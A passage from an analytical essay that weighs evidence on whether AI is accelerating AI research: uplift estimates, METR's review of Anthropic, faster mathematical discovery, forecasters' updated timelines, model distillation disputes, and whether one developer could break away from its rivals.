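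The estimate of the labour required is very sensitive to the acceleration assumed, because the formula involves squaring. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally to progress, an overall acceleration of s requires (2s − 1)² times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for s implies 2.6 to 25 times as much labour, and the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models implies 3.2 times as much.

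Cotra cites as support informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models give them about a 12-fold uplift, up from their estimate of fourfold in March. Such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already concluded, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research, so METR's criticism also extends to surveys that make AI look less capable.

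Anthropic's figure for supervised work allows a rough check on a tenfold uplift. If AI did 26 per cent of researchers' old work and took none of their time, they would have to work 7.4 times as fast on the other 74 per cent to become ten times as productive overall. The share may have risen since August, and AI also helps with the remaining work, but a tenfold uplift implies a great deal of help with work that people still supervise closely.

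Cotra writes in her essay's subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But her reasoning also implies that as ideas get harder to find, the uplift from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice its old pace, because the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. If the uplift stopped at tenfold, progress would gradually slow.

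Cotra's numbers do not yet put the feedback above the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. They estimated that each point on the Epoch index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. If the whole tenfold uplift came during a year in which Anthropic gained 29 points, each point added about 8 per cent (10^(1/29) = 1.08). This calculation assumes that a point means about the same on both indexes, and it overstates the feedback because labour is only part of research effort. But an average over a year hides any recent increase. Cotra's extrapolation requires later points to have added much more than earlier ones, which is possible, though METR's public figures do not show it.

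Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Progress at twice the old pace is a reason for more caution, but it isn't evidence of runaway progress.

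### Discoveries outside the AI companies

If AI speeds up research, discoveries should become more frequent in fields that publish their results. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). They used AI agents to collect public records of discoveries over time and checked whether the pace had changed around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, which avoids arguments about how much a particular system contributed.

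According to results quoted by Human Progress, the discovery of security flaws in software had accelerated sharply, and that of mathematical results had accelerated somewhat. Optimisations, such as rewriting an algorithm to run more efficiently, showed no dramatic acceleration. Cunningham and Rush warned that the data probably still contained mistakes, and that AI companies might be keeping discoveries secret.

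The finding about mathematics was soon out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a whole year, so the recent pace is 16 times as fast. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

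This is much stronger evidence of faster discovery than a benchmark score, because mathematicians had tried to solve these problems for years. It also counts against the idea that AI only solves easy problems that nobody had bothered with. But a proof about prime numbers does not make the next model better at proving things, so mathematics can speed up enormously without AI improving itself.

Optimisations are closer to AI research, since a software intelligence explosion needs more efficient algorithms. The lack of a dramatic acceleration there is only weak evidence for the sceptics. Developers have good reason to hide better training methods, and Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress for that reason. The public record also ends in August, and mathematics changed so much in the following few months that optimisations could have too.

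### What forecasters concluded

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters known for "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely moved. Less than three months later, they changed their minds because of METR's assessment.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) now forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that developers do not deliberately slow down by much. The forecasters define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will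 be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Main measurement behind it | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of tasks that AI does at each level of supervision | Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
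| Extend the uplift that staff report | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch index | Self-reports, or an assumption that all the speed-up came in the past year | December 2027 or July 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | METR's assessment | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely on the same few measurements. METR's assessment, Anthropic's automation figures and staff reports account for nearly everything in the table. If Anthropic's benchmark scores overstate its progress, several of the dates would all move later. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest source for their update.

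The earliest date is also the least reliable. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November. Keeping only the runs that match that acceleration selects unusually explosive futures. Those runs may be right, but the model could also be wrong in some other way, and the forecasters are still trying to find the error. When they also require AI's contribution to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the model gives later dates.

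According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also surprised, having expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thought the result had been obvious for some time, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend.

The writer Benjamin Todd has also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that, on the current trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd says this agrees with other methods, but the AI Futures Project derived one of its dates from the same figures. Both forecasts also predict how much work will be handed over to AI, not whether the pace of research will keep rising.

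Todd's scoring of past forecasts is more independent. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, he compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, were furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about AI's abilities, but he predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

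None of these results depends on Anthropic's internal index or on what its staff say about their own productivity. They are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI progress will soon return to normal. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because greater spending on chips can raise revenue and test scores above expectations, as can better research. AI experts did better than the superforecasters but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

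## Whether one developer could pull away from the rest

Hanson expects growth to speed up but doubts that one project would pull far ahead of the others. Even if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, that doesn't answer his doubt. In his Overcoming Bias post about Go programs, he described a local explosion as a small team's program capturing a large share of the world's income and keeping it for a significant period.

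In 2008 and 2014 the debaters had to imagine such a team, and they pictured a small, secret project whose rivals were too far behind to respond. The leading companies in 2026 only partly fit this description.

### Large companies with large bills

None of the leading developers is small, unlike the team in a basement that Yudkowsky imagined. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. In November 2026 Fortune reported, from the company's stock market filing, that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

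This makes a takeover less far-fetched in one respect, because a large company starts closer to its target. If world output is roughly $100 trillion a year, Anthropic's revenue would have to double 10.6 times to match it, whereas a project with a billion dollars a year would need 16.6 doublings. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days, about 50 times as fast as the world economy. At that rate it would pass today's world output in a little over three years.

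Nobody should expect that, and Fortune reported that growth had already slowed to about 47 per cent a quarter by the third quarter of 2026. But an organisation has grown 50 times as fast as the world economy for a year, and it did so by trading with the world, as Hanson said a successful project would have to. A company with $895 billion of commitments can't easily stop selling and work in isolation.

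The leaders are also large compared with their followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, and that the gap was even wider for OpenAI. Yet OpenAI had only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year, far less than everyone else combined.

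### What developers share and what they hide

Anyone with a credit card can use a leading model. Developers still publish a good deal of research, but they keep quiet about how they train their best models. Google's researchers published the transformer for everyone to copy, whereas in 2026 Anthropic would not let METR publish even its estimates of algorithmic progress.

Developers use new models internally before selling them, if they sell them at all, so outsiders know roughly what these developers can do, but their information is a few months old and they don't know how the models are made. This is much less secrecy than Bostrom imagined in 2014, but more than Hanson thought was usual among software teams, which mostly share their tools.

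### How far behind the followers are

The top American developers are close together. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, were further behind. Since January, the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. At that rate, the four-point gap between OpenAI and Meta was about two months.

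Government testers have made their own comparisons. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Later estimates come from the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Tester and subject | Follower | Time behind the leading closed models |
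|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | Best open-weight models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

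A follower can catch up with the leading developers at one kind of work and still be well behind at another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that people see). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and US government testers, found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models.

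Public tests probably understate how far open models trail the leading ones, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. AISI, however, thinks its own tests slightly underrated open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

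These figures all compare models that the public can use. A local explosion would depend on the models developers use for their own research, and the gap between those could be larger or smaller. Still, a lag of four to ten months is far smaller than the gap in Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the winner's rivals have no comparable system.

### How abilities spread

Ideas spread quickly through papers and conference talks when developers publish them. Employees who change jobs take know-how with them, including which ideas failed, but hiring them is expensive and each knows only part of what the old employer does. Customers who buy access to a model can use it in their own work, including AI research. Developers can also build on a rival's open-weight model. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have been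 doing this with Chinese models.

The most contested method is distillation. A follower sends a leading model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower doesn't need to know how the leader trained its model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling another developer's model is disputed.

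In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Claude and Chinese developers through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, few enough for each to pass as a busy customer. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, though Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the White House also defended open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation at the same time.

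In September, three American security agencies went further and accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They called the practice "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build. Z.ai had allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies described resellers that hide where requests come from, and prompts that ask a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which its developer never meant to sell. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

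China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson instead called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

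Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, is not illegal, though it can break a developer's terms of use. Reuters notes that the practice could weaken American curbs on selling advanced chips to China, because Chinese developers can draw on their rivals' models instead. Just Security reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, says distillation partly explains why Chinese models have improved so fast.

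It hardly matters for Hanson's argument who is right, because neither account suggests that one developer would stay in the lead alone for long. If Chinese companies relied mainly on distillation, American developers could not keep their models' abilities to themselves even when they tried. If the companies mostly did the work themselves, several teams can reach the same abilities independently within months.

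But distillation has limits that would matter more in an explosion. A follower can't distil a model that its developer doesn't sell. Copying alone leaves the follower behind, though a company can add its own research to what it copies. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, therefore overstated the limit when he said that the Chinese can "never get ahead" by distilling American models. Developers may also get better at stopping distillation. The agencies suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them, which would also harm any honest customer who came under suspicion.

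### Feedback across many organisations

When improvements spread between organisations, they keep rivals level and can also make the whole field accelerate, even if no organisation could do so alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models this by extending the reproduction number to a table covering several organisations. Each entry measures how much further progress an improvement at one organisation brings about at another, or at the same one, after allowing for research getting harder. Feedback across the network amplifies itself if the table's largest eigenvalue, which summarises how improvements multiply as they circulate, is above 1.

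Take three identical companies, with numbers invented for illustration. An improvement worth 1 at any company leads to a further 0.7 there, and to 0.2 at each of the other two. Left to itself, a company would get 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34, and the effect would fade. But across all three companies, the total after one round is

0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1

and after two rounds it is 1.21. The extra gains keep growing, although every company's own reproduction number is only 0.7.

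If one of the three companies stops sharing but keeps learning from the other two, the network's number drops to 0.9 and the amplification dies out for all three, including the company that stopped sharing. This case corresponds to Hanson's example of a nation that closes its borders, and here he is right that secrecy is self-defeating.

The result changes if that company's own number is 1.2. When all three share, the network's number is about 1.37, and they accelerate together. If the strong company keeps its improvements to itself, its number stays at 1.2, while the other two fall back to a combined 0.9. It grows more slowly than it would have by sharing, but it pulls away from the others. A company can therefore choose to leave the others behind if its internal feedback can sustain itself.

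One of the paper's scenarios has three closed laboratories, the strongest exactly at the threshold. Another has an open field in which every organisation is below the threshold but improvements spread easily. Takeoff lasts about 6.1 years in the closed scenario and 2.8 in the open one, even though the open field puts in a fifth less effort. In a third scenario, rival blocs work harder but learn from one another slowly. They reach human level soonest, and takeoff then lasts 4.4 years.

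The three scenarios illustrate how different arrangements behave and are not forecasts. Their timescale comes from surveys in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050, and the strengths of the links are assumptions. The mechanism is still sound, and it supports Hanson on locality. But it gives no reason to expect that sharing will keep the process slow, since the scenario with the most sharing has the shortest takeoff.

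### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead of a few months puts a developer further ahead when progress is faster. If everyone moves twice as fast and the follower is still six months behind, the gap equals a year of progress at today's pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives this as one reason to fear self-improving AI, since a wider gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

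If the leader's research doubles in speed, whether the follower stays six months behind depends on how it keeps up. If it has to wait for something that doesn't speed up, such as a leader's product launch or a new data centre, the delay stays the same and the gap in ability doubles. A follower that does its own research, also at twice the speed, needs only three months to cover the ground that used to take six. The table starts with a six-month lead and shows the position a year later.

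| What happens | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 6 | 6 months |
| Both go twice as fast; the follower copies after a fixed six months | 12 | 6 months |
| Both go twice as fast; the follower relies on its own research | 6 | 3 months |
| Both go twice as fast; copying now takes two months | 4 | 2 months |
| Only the leader goes twice as fast | 18 | 9 months |

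A follower that copies the leader trails by the leader's pace multiplied by the copying delay. Faster progress widens the lead unless the delay shrinks in proportion, and the lead narrows if the delay shrinks by more. AI could shorten the delay, since followers can also use it to read papers, reproduce experiments and write training code.

The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. If the leading models were improving 1.4 times as fast by then, which is METR's estimate when it includes every developer, the gap in ability had grown by almost 90%. But in hacking, AISI found that the lag fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in July 2026. That drop would roughly offset the faster improvement, leaving the gap in ability about the same. The July estimate came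 before any open-weight model had matched the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April.

### How a leader could still break away

The case that should worry Hanson is the bottom row of the table, where only the leader speeds up. That could happen if a developer builds AI researchers much better than anything on sale and keeps them for its own use. Rivals could not buy or distil these AI researchers. They could hire away the people who built them, but those people would have to build them again, probably with fewer chips.

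Hanson's test is whether the leader could out-innovate everyone else combined, and the equations for a software explosion allow a rough answer. Suppose the leader has one-eighth of the world's AI chips, about OpenAI's share, and every developer uses the same proportion of its chips to run AI researchers. The other developers together then have seven times as many chips running AI researchers, so the leader needs software more than seven times as efficient to run more researchers than they do.

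Suppose also that the leader's efficiency first doubles in six months, and that all its rivals follow the same path six months later without copying anything. The leader then starts out twice as efficient as its rivals. If r, the returns to software research, is 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5), the leader is only about 3.5 times as efficient as its rivals by the time its own efficiency has risen a thousandfold, and it has half as many AI researchers as the rest of the world. If r is 2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.3), it is 21 times as efficient and has three times as many AI researchers as the rest of the world.

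So a developer could in principle do what Hanson thought implausible, without a secret basement and without being any better at research than its rivals will be six months later. But the conditions are demanding. The feedback has to be strong, nothing important can leak for more than two years, and the leader has to be six months ahead of everyone, including the other top companies. The current leader isn't that far ahead. With a two-month lead and an r of 2, the leader's advantage at the same point is only 3.9-fold, which leaves the rest of the world with most of the AI researchers. The advantage would pass sevenfold about six weeks later, but only if efficiency could keep rising to nearly 5,000 times its starting value.

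Such a limit could also let the followers catch up. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the feedback weakens as a developer exhausts the gains from a given approach to AI. The leader reaches this point first and slows down while its rivals are still improving quickly. To keep its lead, it would need to find a new approach before they catch up.

A developer would also need enough money to pull away. If it reserves its best model for its own researchers, it has to pay for its chips by selling a worse one, and customers can go to a competitor that sells its best. Four American companies are perhaps two months apart, so none of them can hold back much for long without losing business. A company could hold back more if investors or a government funded it without sales, or if even its second-best model were better than any competitor's best.
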